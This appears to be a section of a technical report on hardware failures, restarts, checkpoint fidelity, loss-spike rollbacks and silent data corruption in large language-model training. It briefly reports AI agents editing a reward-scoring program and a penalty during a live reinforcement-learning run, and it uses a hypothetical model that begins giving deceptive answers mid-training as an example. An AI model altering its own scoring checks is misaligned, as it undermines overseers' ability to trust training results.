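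Salpekar and colleagues timed the steps that make up the 10 minutes. If the job gives up its machines and requests new ones, finding replacements can take 5 minutes, though standby machines remove most of this delay. Setting up the connections between GPUs takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step can then take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to compile programs and load data. The team could not repeat the measurements because of the cost of running at this scale, so the figures may not be typical.

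Lao and colleagues report a similar breakdown of restart time for jobs with 8,192 GPUs at a large cloud provider. The average restart took 6.5 minutes, including 1.6 minutes to load the checkpoint. The rest was spent stopping the job, finding machines, connecting GPUs and preparing the software. Faster storage would therefore remove at most a quarter of the delay.

### Keeping the healthy chips at work

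The Gemini 2.5 run avoided most full restarts by continuing with fewer chips. When a machine failed, the system removed only the affected slice of TPUs. Google reports that each failure delayed training by tens of seconds, compared with 10 minutes or more when the whole run had to wait for replacement machines. The rare cases in which this method failed accounted for about half of the time the TPUs were not computing.

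Meta's system does something similar with data-parallel replicas:

1. When a GPU fails, the others detect the failure after a 60-second timeout. Each healthy replica checks whether all its GPUs have received the combined gradients. If they have, it updates its weights. Otherwise it discards the gradients and retries the step.
2. The healthy replicas set up the all-reduce again without the failed replica and continue training. Meta wrote its own all-reduce software to make this possible.
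3. The failed replica restarts with a replacement machine. Suppose the others are about to begin step 100. While they compute their gradients, the returning replica copies the weights and optimizer state from the end of step 99 out of a healthy replica's memory.
4. The returning replica has processed no text in step 100, so it sends a gradient of zero. This adds nothing to the sum, but the replica receives the same combined gradient as the others. It applies this gradient to the same weights and optimizer state, so it finishes step 100 with an identical copy of the model. In step 101 it processes text again.

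The zero gradient works because a replica affects the others' weights only through the gradients it contributes. The returning replica therefore doesn't have to repeat the steps it missed, and the others usually don't have to wait for it to catch up. Until it returns, each step processes less text, which could affect the finished model as well as training speed.

Salpekar and colleagues tested the system once at full scale, with 98,304 GPUs in 12 replicas. They report that the time for which all GPUs stand still falls from 10 minutes to 3. If a failed replica takes 10 minutes to return, the other 11 can work for 7 of them, and the effective training time rises from 44% to (8 + 7 × 11/12)/18, or 80%. (The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, which would give 68%.)

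The 3-minute figure is partly a forecast. In the test, all training stopped for about 3 minutes after the failure and for another 100 seconds when the replica returned. The team traced 90 seconds of this to a power-control feature and a software bug. They expected fixes to remove those 90 seconds but had not yet repeated the test. The measured stalls would give an effective training time of about 72%. At one failure every 50 minutes, the rate that Meta's 32,000-GPU job implies, a 3-minute stall would give 93%, compared with 80% for full restarts.

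Even when the method works, one broken GPU takes 8,192 out of service, because its whole replica has to restart. With smaller replicas, a failure would stop fewer GPUs, but each replica must hold the complete training state, so each GPU would need more memory. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas and moved some of the optimizer state to the servers' ordinary memory.

### Faster replacements and restarts

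TrainMover speeds up the replacement of a failed machine by preparing a standby in advance. The standby runs a practice training step, using recorded messages in place of those it would receive from other machines. It therefore compiles its programs and sets up its memory before it joins the job. Most machines in a run do similar work, so one standby can prepare for the first, middle and last stages of the pipeline and replace almost any machine. When it joins, the system changes only the connections that involved the failed machine.

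On 1,024 GPUs, Lao and colleagues measured less than 30 seconds of downtime for unexpected failures and less than 20 seconds for planned replacements. An ordinary restart took almost 300 seconds, not counting the time needed to find new machines. These figures also exclude the time needed to locate the fault, which can be minutes. The other machines must return to the same checkpoint as the standby machine, so the job still loses work unless it saves a copy in memory at every step. Lao and colleagues project large savings for 64,000 or more GPUs, but they assume that downtime stays the same as with 1,024.

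A temporary network fault or a contained memory error can stop a training program but leave the GPU usable, so a run can sometimes restart on the same hardware. Kim and colleagues cite ByteDance data in which such restarts resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs, and a study of 256 GPUs in which they resolved 73%.

For these failures, Leto keeps the weights and optimizer state in memory that survives a crash of the training program. A second program, already waiting on the same GPU with its connections prepared, then takes over. To recover from damaged memory, Leto stores extra data from which it can reconstruct lost parts of the state. It also updates the weights in small blocks, so that it can finish an interrupted update without going back to a checkpoint.

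In tests on 6 and 72 A100 GPUs, Leto recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpointing systems. One comparison system, which combined in-memory checkpoints with a prepared standby, needed 88 seconds to recover a job with 64 GPUs. It spent 53 of those seconds repeating lost work, which Leto mostly avoids. The paper also reports more than 95% productive time on 131,072 GPUs, but this comes from a simulation of failures that leave the hardware usable. If a GPU is broken, Leto has to fall back on ordinary checkpoints.

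Lee and colleagues propose assigning each share of the batch to several replicas, so that if one fails, another can compute the missing gradient and the step still uses the whole batch. The replicas compute the extra shares only when needed, but this still takes two to three times the normal computation on average, which would be wasteful on today's clusters. In simulations with up to 600,000 GPUs, the method reduced training time by 40–50% compared with ordinary replication, which computes every duplicate share at every step.

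### Do failures limit the size of a run?

Epoch AI argues that hardware failures will not limit the size of training runs in the near or medium term. It defines the limit as the point where saving a checkpoint takes as long as the average time between failures. If each GPU fails once in 50,000 hours and a save takes 2.5 seconds, the limit is about 70 million GPUs. Saving to other GPUs' memory would raise it to about 560 million. If models grow along with the clusters, the limit rises to at least 94 billion.

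These limits leave out the time needed to restart. At the failure rate Epoch AI uses, a cluster of 300,000 GPUs has a failure every 10 minutes. If a restart also takes 10 minutes, Daly's equation gives at most 37% useful time, even with perfect checkpointing. A cluster with 3-minute stalls would reach the same 37% limit at 1 million GPUs, and one with 20-second stalls at 9 million, if the stalls didn't get longer as the cluster grew.

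Epoch AI assumes that a spare machine is ready and can read its state directly from another GPU's memory. Keeping enough spares should not be a problem, since a cluster of a million GPUs would lose about 20 servers an hour, and 480 spare servers, or 0.4% of the cluster, would cover a day of failures. But reading the state is only a small part of the delay in Meta's measurements, and the time needed to connect the GPUs grows with the cluster. Lee and colleagues project that a system with 600,000 GPUs could fail every 5 minutes and need more than an hour to restart. Such a restart would have only about a six-in-a-million chance of finishing before another failure.

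Meta's measurements are strong evidence against restarting all 100,000 GPUs after every failure, but they don't show that training at that scale is impractical. Meta's own system avoids most of the delay, and Google's system kept its TPUs computing for most of the Gemini 2.5 run. Epoch AI's general conclusion is therefore plausible if most of the cluster can keep running while a small part recovers. But its limit of 70 million GPUs isn't a useful guide to what current systems can do, because restarts become a serious problem at a scale hundreds of times smaller.

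The largest test described here is Meta's single short run with 98,304 GPUs, so estimates for larger clusters come from projections and simulations. Cost may discourage larger runs before failures make them impossible. At 80% effective training time, Meta's cluster would lose as much computing time as almost 20,000 GPUs would provide running continuously.

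## Is an interrupted run still the same experiment?

An interrupted run can recover within minutes and still produce a different model than it would have without the fault. The software may restore the training state incompletely, the restarted job may use different chips, or engineers may change the settings while the run is stopped.

### When resumption is exact

Let Sₜ be the training state after step t, as a complete checkpoint would save it. Each step applies a function F to this state:

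Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ)

F stands for everything else that determines the result, including the code, the settings, the data set and the way the chips do the arithmetic. If the software restores S₁₀₀ bit for bit, and F is deterministic and hasn't changed, step 101 and every later step will give the same results as they would have without the interruption. *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026), a study of training on hardware with scheduled interruptions, reports that an interrupted run of GPT-2, a small language model, exactly matched the continuous run when its full state was restored.

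Small projects also need to save the complete training state. *CropCop* (2026) describes an image classifier for plant health, trained on a platform that limits session length. Its checkpoints also hold the loss scaler, a factor that keeps small gradients from rounding to zero, and a fingerprint of the settings. This was meant to prevent an interrupted session from "silently becoming a different experiment".

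### How resumption goes wrong

A resumed run can easily start at the wrong place in the data because several worker processes usually read ahead and prepare examples before the model needs them. If the checkpoint records how far the workers have read, the resumed run skips the examples that were prepared but not yet used. If it records only the start of the current file, the run repeats examples. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) describes pausing all the workers to collect their positions, which takes about 8 seconds with four workers and 1 gigabyte of waiting data. The paper's own system avoids most of this delay by preparing the positions one step early. *Zephon* (2026) reprocesses unfinished portions of the data after a restart and drops the records that the model has already received.

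A restart can also lose the random-number state. If the program sets the original seed again, dropout repeats the patterns it used at the start of the run, and the data may start again from the first example in the original order. *CropCop* avoids part of this problem by calculating each random alteration of an image from the seed, the epoch number and the image's identifier, so the alteration doesn't depend on how many random numbers the program has already drawn.

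Losing the optimizer state changes the size of the updates. Adam divides its running average of the gradients by the square root of its running average of their squares. Just after a reset, both averages come from a single gradient g, so the ratio is g/|g|, or plus or minus 1, and every weight moves by the full learning rate, however small its gradient is. Developers who deliberately reset the optimizer start again with a very low learning rate. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes such a reset halfway through training its largest model. The learning rate took 1,000 steps to return to its peak. The loss initially rose from 0.88 to 1.10, but the team changed the data at the same time, so the reset may not have caused the rise.

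Rounding the saved state does less obvious damage. The common 2-byte format bf16 cannot represent any number between 1 and about 1.0078. If thousands of small updates have raised a weight from 1 to 1.003, a checkpoint in that format stores the weight as 1 and loses those updates. *360Brew* (2025), a report on a ranking and recommendation model, explains that its developers kept the updates and the optimizer state in 4-byte numbers because lower precision hurt performance significantly.

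Even a perfect checkpoint can't guarantee that a resumed run will exactly match an uninterrupted one if the number of GPUs changes. With fewer GPUs, each one adds up more gradients before the all-reduce, and this different grouping can change the last digits of the sums. *Goku* (2025), a report on video-generating models, credits reloaded checkpoints with ensuring reproducibility and also describes loading them onto a different number of GPUs. In that case, the training steps after the reload probably won't match exactly, even if the restored state is identical.

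These errors often have little effect on final accuracy. The study of scheduled interruptions compared five ways of resuming an image classifier's training, and their accuracies fell within about 0.6 percentage points of one another, a spread that different seeds could explain. One method lowered the learning rate by elapsed time instead of completed steps and scored 87.0%, against 87.3% for a proper resumption. But the experiment was small and kept the rest of the state intact. A language-model run that restarted its data from the beginning after every interruption would train on the early examples far too often.

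### A test for a small team

A team can check its own checkpoints in 200 steps:

1. Switch on deterministic mode and train for 200 steps without a break. After each step, record a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the weights and optimizer state.
2. Repeat the whole run. If the hashes differ, the training itself is nondeterministic, and a mismatch after resuming would not prove that the checkpoint is at fault.
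3. Start again with the same settings, save after 100 steps and close the program. Open it again, load the checkpoint and train for the other 100 steps.
4. Compare the hashes with those of the unbroken run.

The interrupted run must use the 200-step learning-rate schedule from the start. The save should also fall in the middle of a pass through the data, because if one pass takes exactly 100 steps, a loader that wrongly returns to the beginning could go undetected. Dropout and other sources of randomness should be on if the real experiment uses them.

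If the hashes differ right after loading, the software has saved or restored the state incorrectly. If they match after loading but differ one step later, the team should compare the examples in the batch, the learning rate and the random-number state. If the training code has no deterministic mode, the team can still check that both runs use the same examples and learning rates, and that their weights differ no more than those of two uninterrupted runs.

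*ZOCheck* (2026) points out that two runs can have loss curves that look the same when their weights differ, so comparing curves is not enough to show that an interrupted run matches an uninterrupted one. The paper describes a checkpointing system for a type of fine-tuning that needs no backward pass. Its tests hashed all the weights after every step, and runs with one failure and with three matched the uninterrupted run bit for bit.

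### Training with missing replicas

Meta's system for 100,000 GPUs deliberately gives up an exact match with an uninterrupted run. While a replica is missing, training continues with less text per step. The failed replica later resumes where it left off in its data, so the run doesn't lose any text, but the model trains on that text later and in different batches.

Salpekar and colleagues tested the effect of missing replicas on 256 GPUs, with mixture-of-experts models that use 3 billion parameters per token. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens, and the team began removing replicas after 200 billion. In the harshest setting, they removed three replicas at a time for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. They compared training loss and results on coding, reasoning, mathematics and general text with those of a normal run. Progress fluctuated more for a while, especially with three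 replicas missing, but the team saw no distinguishable difference by the end.

The team also tried lowering the learning rate while replicas were missing. If h of N replicas are working, the square-root correction multiplies the normal learning rate η by √(h/N). The reason is that fewer replicas give a noisier gradient. If one replica's gradient has random noise of size σ, the average over h replicas has noise of about σ/√h. With the correction, the random part of an update has the size

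η · √(h/N) · σ/√h = ησ/√N

which doesn't depend on how many replicas are missing. (This is exact only for simple gradient descent, since Adam also rescales the gradients.) With 11 of 12 replicas, the learning rate falls by about 4%. The correction reduced the fluctuations and generally worked better than multiplying by h/N. It made no clear difference to the final result.

The experiment is good evidence that a smaller batch does not by itself damage a model of this size. In one respect it was much harsher than the real case, where a replica would be missing for only about 20 steps at a time. But with a failure every 18 minutes, replicas would leave and return more than 200 times in 11,000 steps, compared with twice in the experiment. Each return increases the batch size, which can itself disrupt training. *COPUS* (2026), which describes a system that adjusts the batch size during training,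 reports brief jumps in the loss when the batch grows, because the learning rate rises before Adam's running average has adjusted. A replica's return also raises the learning rate under the square-root correction, although a 4% change in batch size should be far less disruptive.

Model size is a bigger problem for the extrapolation. In *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023) found no explosive instability in models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, a moderate amount at 65 billion and much more at 546 billion. Meta's small models might therefore tolerate changes that would destabilise a large one. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that the extrapolation is questionable, and their only full-scale run was short. They also did not measure refusals, deception or any other behaviour that a safety study might examine.

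### Rewinding a run after a loss spike

Engineers sometimes interrupt a run themselves because of a loss spike, a sudden rise in the training loss. Faulty chips can cause spikes, but spikes also occur on sound hardware. In 2022, Google's engineers saw roughly 20 of them while training PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. Molybog and colleagues recount that the engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches. The spike didn't return. The skipped batches also caused no spike when the engineers later fed them to the model, so the original spikes must have come from an interaction between the text and the model's state at that moment.

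Meta's engineers made more varied changes to OPT-175B, and released their logbook with the research. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures in two months. When the loss diverged, the engineers lowered the learning rate and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, choosing one after which the activations in the final layer would shrink instead of growing without limit. They also lowered the threshold for clipping large gradients from 1.0 to 0.3, replaced AdamW (a variant of Adam) with a simpler optimizer and then switched back, and installed a newer version of their training software during the run. They had planned for the learning rate to rise at first and then fall in a straight line, but the published graph of the actual rate is irregular.

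Some developers have since automated these decisions. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, describes software that skips an update when it detects a spike and randomly returns the data to later batches. If the spike continues, the software lowers the learning rate. The report distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can lower test scores almost to the level of random guessing.

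*K2-Horizon* gives an unusually full account, including parts of the runs that the team later discarded. It defines a spike as a loss that exceeds its recent median by more than five times the normal fluctuation. In this table, a rollback means going back more than 250 steps, the interval between checkpoints.

| Model | Spikes in the final run | Spikes in discarded parts | Rollbacks | Longest rollback, in steps |
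|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

The longest rollback of the 7B model discarded about 440 billion tokens of training. In the first phase of the 375B run, 69% of the spikes occurred in parts of training that the team discarded, so someone who saw only the final loss curve would think the run was much more stable than it was.

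Restarting from the same checkpoint does not always give the same result. Near step 199,555 of the 375B run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked again within a few steps. A rollback to step 196,000 got past this point, but further spikes followed. The run then resumed from step 200,500 more than 40 times before a rollback to step 200,000 let it continue. Because the attempts from step 199,500 did not all end the same way, the final run was partly a selection among random outcomes.

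Other teams have found that they can leave spikes alone. *BioMatrix* (2026), a report on models for biological data, compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and found about the same validation loss. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traced two early spikes to text with very little variety, such as one token repeated thousands of times, and its developers filtered out such samples.

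Skipping data does not always work as it did for PaLM. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), removing batches with unusually high loss and restoring an earlier optimizer state only delayed the next spike. The paper concludes that the instability was already present in the weights and the optimizer. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists several possible mechanisms for spikes in large runs and treats the choice between them as an open problem.

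### Why the recipe is incomplete

A published recipe usually gives the planned settings, including the architecture, data and learning rate. If engineers change the run after seeing the loss, the finished model also depends on those changes, which depend on what happened in that particular run. The recipe can include automatic rules. *K2-Horizon*, for instance, publishes the loss values at which its monitor restarts a run. But its engineers also decided some rollbacks themselves, and another team might have gone back further or lowered the learning rate.

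*Interactive Training* (2025), which presents software for adjusting a run in progress, acknowledges that different experts may intervene differently and get different models. The software therefore logs every change so that others can replay it. The log helps researchers reconstruct the original run, but it is much less useful for a run with a new seed, because loss spikes will come at different steps and researchers can't tell from the log how the original engineers would have responded to them. To estimate how results vary across seeds, researchers need a rule for intervening that they can apply to every run.

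The changes can also go well beyond recovering from spikes. *AutoRL* (2026) describes AI agents that manage reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its answers. In one run, the agents repaired the scoring program four times and twice adjusted a penalty that limits how far the model moves from a reference model, without stopping the training. In a separate coding project, the set of tasks shrank from more than 700 to 453. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a pre-training team that stopped two pilot runs after 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens and revised the data and settings before the main run. The team recorded what it had tried and why some of it failed, which a description of the final settings would leave out.

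### When this matters for a safety claim

Interventions matter most in studies of when a behaviour appears during training. Suppose researchers test a model every 5,000 steps and find that it starts giving deceptive answers between steps 195,000 and 200,000. In the first phase of the 375B K2-Horizon run, this interval contains repeated restarts and a rollback of more than 3,000 steps. The behaviour might come from the training data, or the disturbance might have affected when it appeared. If engineers had also lowered the learning rate in this interval, that could be another cause. Zhang and colleagues found that learning-rate changes clearly affected OPT-175B's validation results.

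Step numbers can also be misleading. Numbering restarts at one in the 375B model's second phase. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on a 120-billion-parameter model, describes a run that had reached step 3,009 when its last checkpoint turned out to be unreadable. The next stage of training started from step 2,909, so the logs contain two versions of the same 100 steps. Researchers who combine such logs need to know which version led to the checkpoint they are testing.

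A checkpoint can be atypical even when the loss curve looks normal. During a later training stage of the 3.7B K2-Horizon model, scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by about 28 percentage points at one checkpoint. Scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by about 15 points. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested, and the loss showed no spike. A safety study that tested only the low checkpoint could mistake a temporary change for a lasting one, so researchers should test neighbouring checkpoints before saying when a behaviour appeared.

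The K2-Horizon models also allow a better comparison, because the 7B and 32B models trained on the same batches in the same order. The team rolled back the 7B model 43 times and the 32B model 13 times, at least partly in response to different spikes. If a behaviour appeared at the same point in both models, the data would be a more likely cause than an intervention. If it appeared in only one, the difference in size could also explain it.

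The history of a run matters much less for a claim about the finished model. If a released model gives harmful answers to 9% of a set of requests, that measurement is correct whether its developers rewound the training once or 40 times. The history also matters less in the hypothetical experiment with customer-service dialogues, because all ten fine-tuning runs start from the same weights. Interventions in the original training can't explain differences between those runs, although they could be part of the reason this model loses its refusals so easily. To find out whether other models do the same, the team would have to fine-tune models from other training runs.

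## What happens when a chip computes wrong numbers without reporting an error?

Silent data corruption (SDC) occurs when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without signaling an error. The training software uses the wrong number as if it were correct, and the all-reduce can spread the error to every replica. Unlike a rollback or a changed learning rate, which appears in a run's logs, silent corruption usually leaves no record, so engineers have to infer it from its effects or repeat the computation and compare the results.

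### Why memory protection doesn't help

GPUs used for training protect their memory with error-correcting codes (ECC). The hardware stores extra check bits with the data, so it can detect and usually correct a bit that flips in storage. But ECC protects a number only after the chip has computed it. If a faulty circuit computes 6 × 7 as 46, the memory stores 46 with valid check bits.

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) lists three sources of lasting faults: defects that factory tests miss, weak spots that fail early in a chip's life, and wear. Some faults hold a point in a circuit permanently at 0 or 1. Others slow a signal slightly, so it arrives after the circuit has read the value. Slow signals may cause errors only at certain voltages or clock speeds, so a defective chip can work correctly most of the time. Cosmic rays can also flip a bit in a healthy chip, but those errors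 don't keep recurring on the same device.

Many faults develop after deployment. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. About 25% of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, 25% in the first two months, another 10% by six months and 40% around a year after deployment. Once a GPU started making errors, it typically made more of them over time. The vendor's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the arithmetic circuits. A cluster can therefore pass every test at the start of a long run and still develop faults before the run ends, although the timing may differ for other chips and workloads.

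The faults also appeared only in certain number formats or with certain inputs. The team tested four of the GPUs on matrix multiplication. All four gave correct results in the two 16-bit formats, but each failed in 32-bit arithmetic, 64-bit arithmetic or both. Zheng and colleagues suggest that high-precision circuits are larger and so have more places for a defect. In another test, one GPU made errors only when its inputs fell within certain ranges. Clock speeds, thermal readings and ECC counts did not reveal these faults.

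ECC can also miss the memory errors it is meant to catch. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance GPU that saved a 32-bit number in the forward pass and read it back in the backward pass with one bit changed and no ECC error reported.

### Fifteen faulty servers and their healthy partners

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) measured how real faults affect a model. They used 15 servers, or nodes, that a cloud platform had withdrawn because they computed wrong results. Some of these nodes had worked correctly until they were used for training. The team paired each faulty node with a healthy one and trained the same model on both. The compiler fixed the order of operations, and all the healthy nodes gave identical results, so any difference within a pair had to come from the faulty hardware.

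An error in one layer changes the input to the next, which makes it hard to tell new errors from the effects of old ones. The team therefore ran the comparison in three ways:

1. After each attention or feed-forward computation, the software compared the two results and replaced the faulty node's result with the correct one.
2. The software let each node compute its gradients for a whole step, compared them, and then copied the healthy node's updated weights to the faulty node.
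3. The software corrected nothing, so the errors could accumulate.

In the first experiment, three nodes made no errors. On the worst node, 2.9% of the values from the forward attention computation were wrong, compared with about one in 15 billion on another node. The errors often came in bursts separated by long periods when every result was correct. On one node, the wrong values in a single result were off by more than 1,000 times the correct value on average.

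The second experiment measured how much these errors changed the gradient. If g is the correct gradient and g′ the faulty node's gradient, the relative noise is

‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of the vector. The worst value at any step on any node was 5.1%. In a large run, the all-reduce would dilute this further. If one of 128 replicas had this much noise, the error in the average would be only about 0.04% of the length of that replica's gradient (5.1% / 128).

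In the third experiment, each pair trained a model with about 8 billion parameters for 2,500 steps. The loss curves were nearly identical, but the weights steadily drifted apart. One node made no errors for the first 450 steps, and its weights then quickly began to drift from its partner's. The weights drifted at about the same rate on most nodes, although some nodes made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that corruption starts the drift and that training then increases it. Adding the same numbers in a different order can also make two runs diverge, so the drift doesn't show that the corrupted models were worse. The runs were also short, at about 2.6 billion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for the first Llama model.

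The team then fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They counted how many answers differed from those of the model trained on a healthy node. For comparison, they also trained a model on a healthy node with a different seed, which changed the order of the examples.

| Test | Accuracy, healthy node | Answers changed by a second seed | Answers changed by faulty nodes |
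|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 90.8% | 6.7% | 0–6.2%, but 100% on node 6 |
| MathQA | 37.2% | 56.8% | 0–42.2% |
| ScienceQA | 84.2% | 14.6% | 0–21.5% |
| OpenbookQA | 83.8% | 18.7% | 0–17.4% |
| BoolQ | 90.1% | 5.3% | 0–4.1% |
| RACE | 87.5% | 10.0% | 0–7.0%, but 100% on node 6 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that corruption changed no more answers than a new seed did. This holds for most of the results, but on ScienceQA six nodes changed more answers than the second seed. Those six nodes were no less accurate than the healthy node. One extra seed is too few to tell whether 21.5% is outside the normal range.

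Node 6 was the serious exception. Its accuracy on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test, fell to zero after a loss spike near the end of fine-tuning. Two other nodes also had spikes on this task, but theirs came earlier and the models recovered. Node 6 also scored zero on RACE. Random guessing would get some answers right, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

Node 6's gradient noise never exceeded 0.4% in the earlier experiments, whereas the node with 5.1% noise produced normal models on all six tasks. The size of the errors in a short test therefore predicted the damage poorly. One possible reason is that Node 6 made worse errors during uninterrupted fine-tuning. The constant comparisons in the earlier experiments may have slowed the chips down, and Ma and colleagues found signs that less heavily loaded chips make fewer errors.

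These experiments probably overstate the typical effect of one bad server in a large run, because every model trained entirely on faulty hardware. But they may understate the risk of a loss spike, since a real run is much longer and gives a fault many more chances to cause one.

### Corruption in production runs

A case at ByteDance shows how confusing these faults are. A model's loss spiked during training, and a second run from the same checkpoint had a similar spike. The third and fourth runs were normal. At least six of the ten runs had spikes, and the later spikes came at completely different steps. The engineers took the suspect machines offline and confirmed that one GPU was defective.

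ByteDance's engineers tested the GPU itself, which gave them stronger evidence of a fault than the irregular spikes did. The spikes alone would not have proved that the chip was faulty, because repeated restarts of the largest K2-Horizon model from one checkpoint also gave different outcomes, and nobody traced those to a faulty chip.

Silent corruption can also end in an ordinary crash. In a mixture-of-experts model, the software counts how many tokens go to each expert and reserves memory to match. Zheng and colleagues describe a GPU that corrupted this bookkeeping. The program stopped several lines later with an error about mismatched sizes, although the code there was correct. Engineers look for a software bug in such cases, sometimes for weeks, and a failure log may list the crash as a software fault.

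At the other extreme, corruption in a case at Meta affected only 32 consecutive parameters out of 2 trillion. An error that small is unlikely to be visible in the loss, and even much broader damage can be hard to detect that way. When Zheng and colleagues deliberately changed 10% of the values in a model's computations by 1% or 10%, the loss initially moved by less than 5%, and normal fluctuations increasingly hid the difference.

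### How often it happens

Lei and colleagues provide the best count, because their system, AEGIS, checks arithmetic throughout training rather than only after a problem appears. It found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. The table also includes figures from Meta and Google. The GPU-hours for the two Meta runs are calculated from the published run sizes and failure rates.

| Run or deployment | GPU-hours | Events counted | GPU-hours per event |
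|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 21 million | 6 interruptions attributed to SDC | 3.5 million |
| Meta, later 32,000-GPU job | about 56 million | 37 interruptions from invalid numbers or SDC | 1.5 million |
| ByteDance, AEGIS | 35 million | 18 incidents, visible or not | 1.9 million |
| ByteDance, AEGIS | 35 million | 3 incidents that caused visible failures | 12 million |
| Google, first Gemini | not published | one event "every week or two" | unknown |

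The rates are closer than one might expect, but they measure different things. Meta's Llama 3 figure includes only corruption that interrupted the run and that engineers then identified. At ByteDance, only 3 of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure. If the same proportion held for Llama 3, its six interruptions would imply about 36 incidents in total, but these counts are too small for a reliable estimate. Meta's later figure may be too high, because invalid numbers can also come from software or unstable training.

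Google estimated how often corruption would affect training, but its figure can't be converted to a rate per chip without the number of TPUs. At the AEGIS rate, a run on roughly 6,000 to 12,000 chips would have one incident every week or two. That is a plausible size for such a run, so the figures don't obviously conflict.

An average rate also doesn't show how concentrated the problem is. Seven servers caused all 37 of Meta's later interruptions. ByteDance had 13 incidents in the first half of the AEGIS deployment and 5 in the second, after operators had removed the GPUs that AEGIS identified.

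At the AEGIS rate, an academic team that fine-tunes a model on eight GPUs for a day has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of an incident. A team that owns a defective GPU faces a much higher risk, and that GPU could affect many of its experiments.

### What injected faults add

Researchers who use real defective hardware can't choose when or where an error occurs. They can if they inject faults through software, but the results then depend on how realistic those faults are.

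Tyagi and colleagues simulated faults in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 and collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output that the chip's own protection would miss. They then trained small GPT-2 models on 16 GPUs and applied these patterns to one GPU's computations. Across 7,664 complete runs, they varied the number format, when the fault began and the share of steps it affected.

Between 57% and 76% of the runs, depending on the format and model size, finished within 1% of the normal perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. These percentages depend on the mix of faults the team chose to test, so they don't estimate how many real faults are harmless. Faults that affected up to 1% of steps made no detectable difference to perplexity, but those that affected 5% or more did damage. Faults that began early in training did more harm.

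The number format affected how a fault showed itself. For the smaller model, these were the outcomes:

| Format | Crashed | Finished with changed perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits) | 16.7% | 11.0% |
| BF16 (16 bits, wider range) | 26.9% | 6.3% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 41.9% | 0.5% |

With FP8, a fault tended either to do no lasting harm or to crash the run. FP16 had the fewest crashes but the most runs that finished with a damaged model. Anyone who relies on the finished model might prefer a crash, because it reveals the fault. When a fault affected every step in FP16, the median perplexity was still normal at about 28.6, but the worst 5% of runs reached 192 or more.

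The team also tested the larger models on the Children's Book Test and the Winograd Schema Challenge, which measure language understanding. Some models with almost normal perplexity scored lower than the models trained without faults, so measuring perplexity alone would have missed some of the damage.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested which computations are most sensitive to one-off errors by flipping four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers during 1% of training steps. In attention, a model compares a "query" from one token with "keys" from others to decide which tokens to draw on, then combines the "values" of those tokens. Errors in the values or the feed-forward layers caused a large jump in the loss that mostly faded. Errors in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training, probably because the softmax,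 which turns the comparisons into proportions, hides the size of the error while the model still attends to the wrong tokens.

The result is a good reason not to judge corruption by the immediate change in loss. It is weaker evidence of how often real chips cause lasting harm, because real faults tend to recur on the same chip and often produce regular patterns of errors, whereas these were random. Both studies also used models with well under a billion parameters in their main damage experiments.

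### Stress tests and idle machines

The simplest way to look for a bad chip is to give it calculations with known answers. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, three such tests detected between 20% and 37.5% of ByteDance's confirmed defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues report that the vendor's diagnostic tests detected only two of eight faulty machines, although an earlier ByteDance figure for such tests was about 70%. All eight machines had passed screening before they entered the training cluster, so machines with easily detected faults had already been removed.

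A fault may appear only with a particular operation, range of inputs or level of load, and even then it may not appear every time. One of ByteDance's faulty GPUs ran the same small training job 50 times and produced a different loss only once.

For the first Gemini models, Google scanned idle and standby machines for silent data corruption. This takes almost no time away from training, but it can't check a chip while it is training the model, which is when a fault that develops with use would corrupt the run.

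### Replaying the work on other machines

ByteDance's SDCHunter, the system that Zheng and colleagues describe, repeats the work that caused the alarm:

1. After a loss spike or an unexplained error, the software reloads the latest checkpoint. It divides the data-parallel groups into two halves and gives both halves the same batches, so each group has a counterpart that should compute exactly the same numbers.
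2. For fewer than 100 steps, it calculates a hash of the numbers that pass between pipeline stages and compares the hashes of the counterparts. If two groups disagree, a third copy on spare machines can show which one is wrong.
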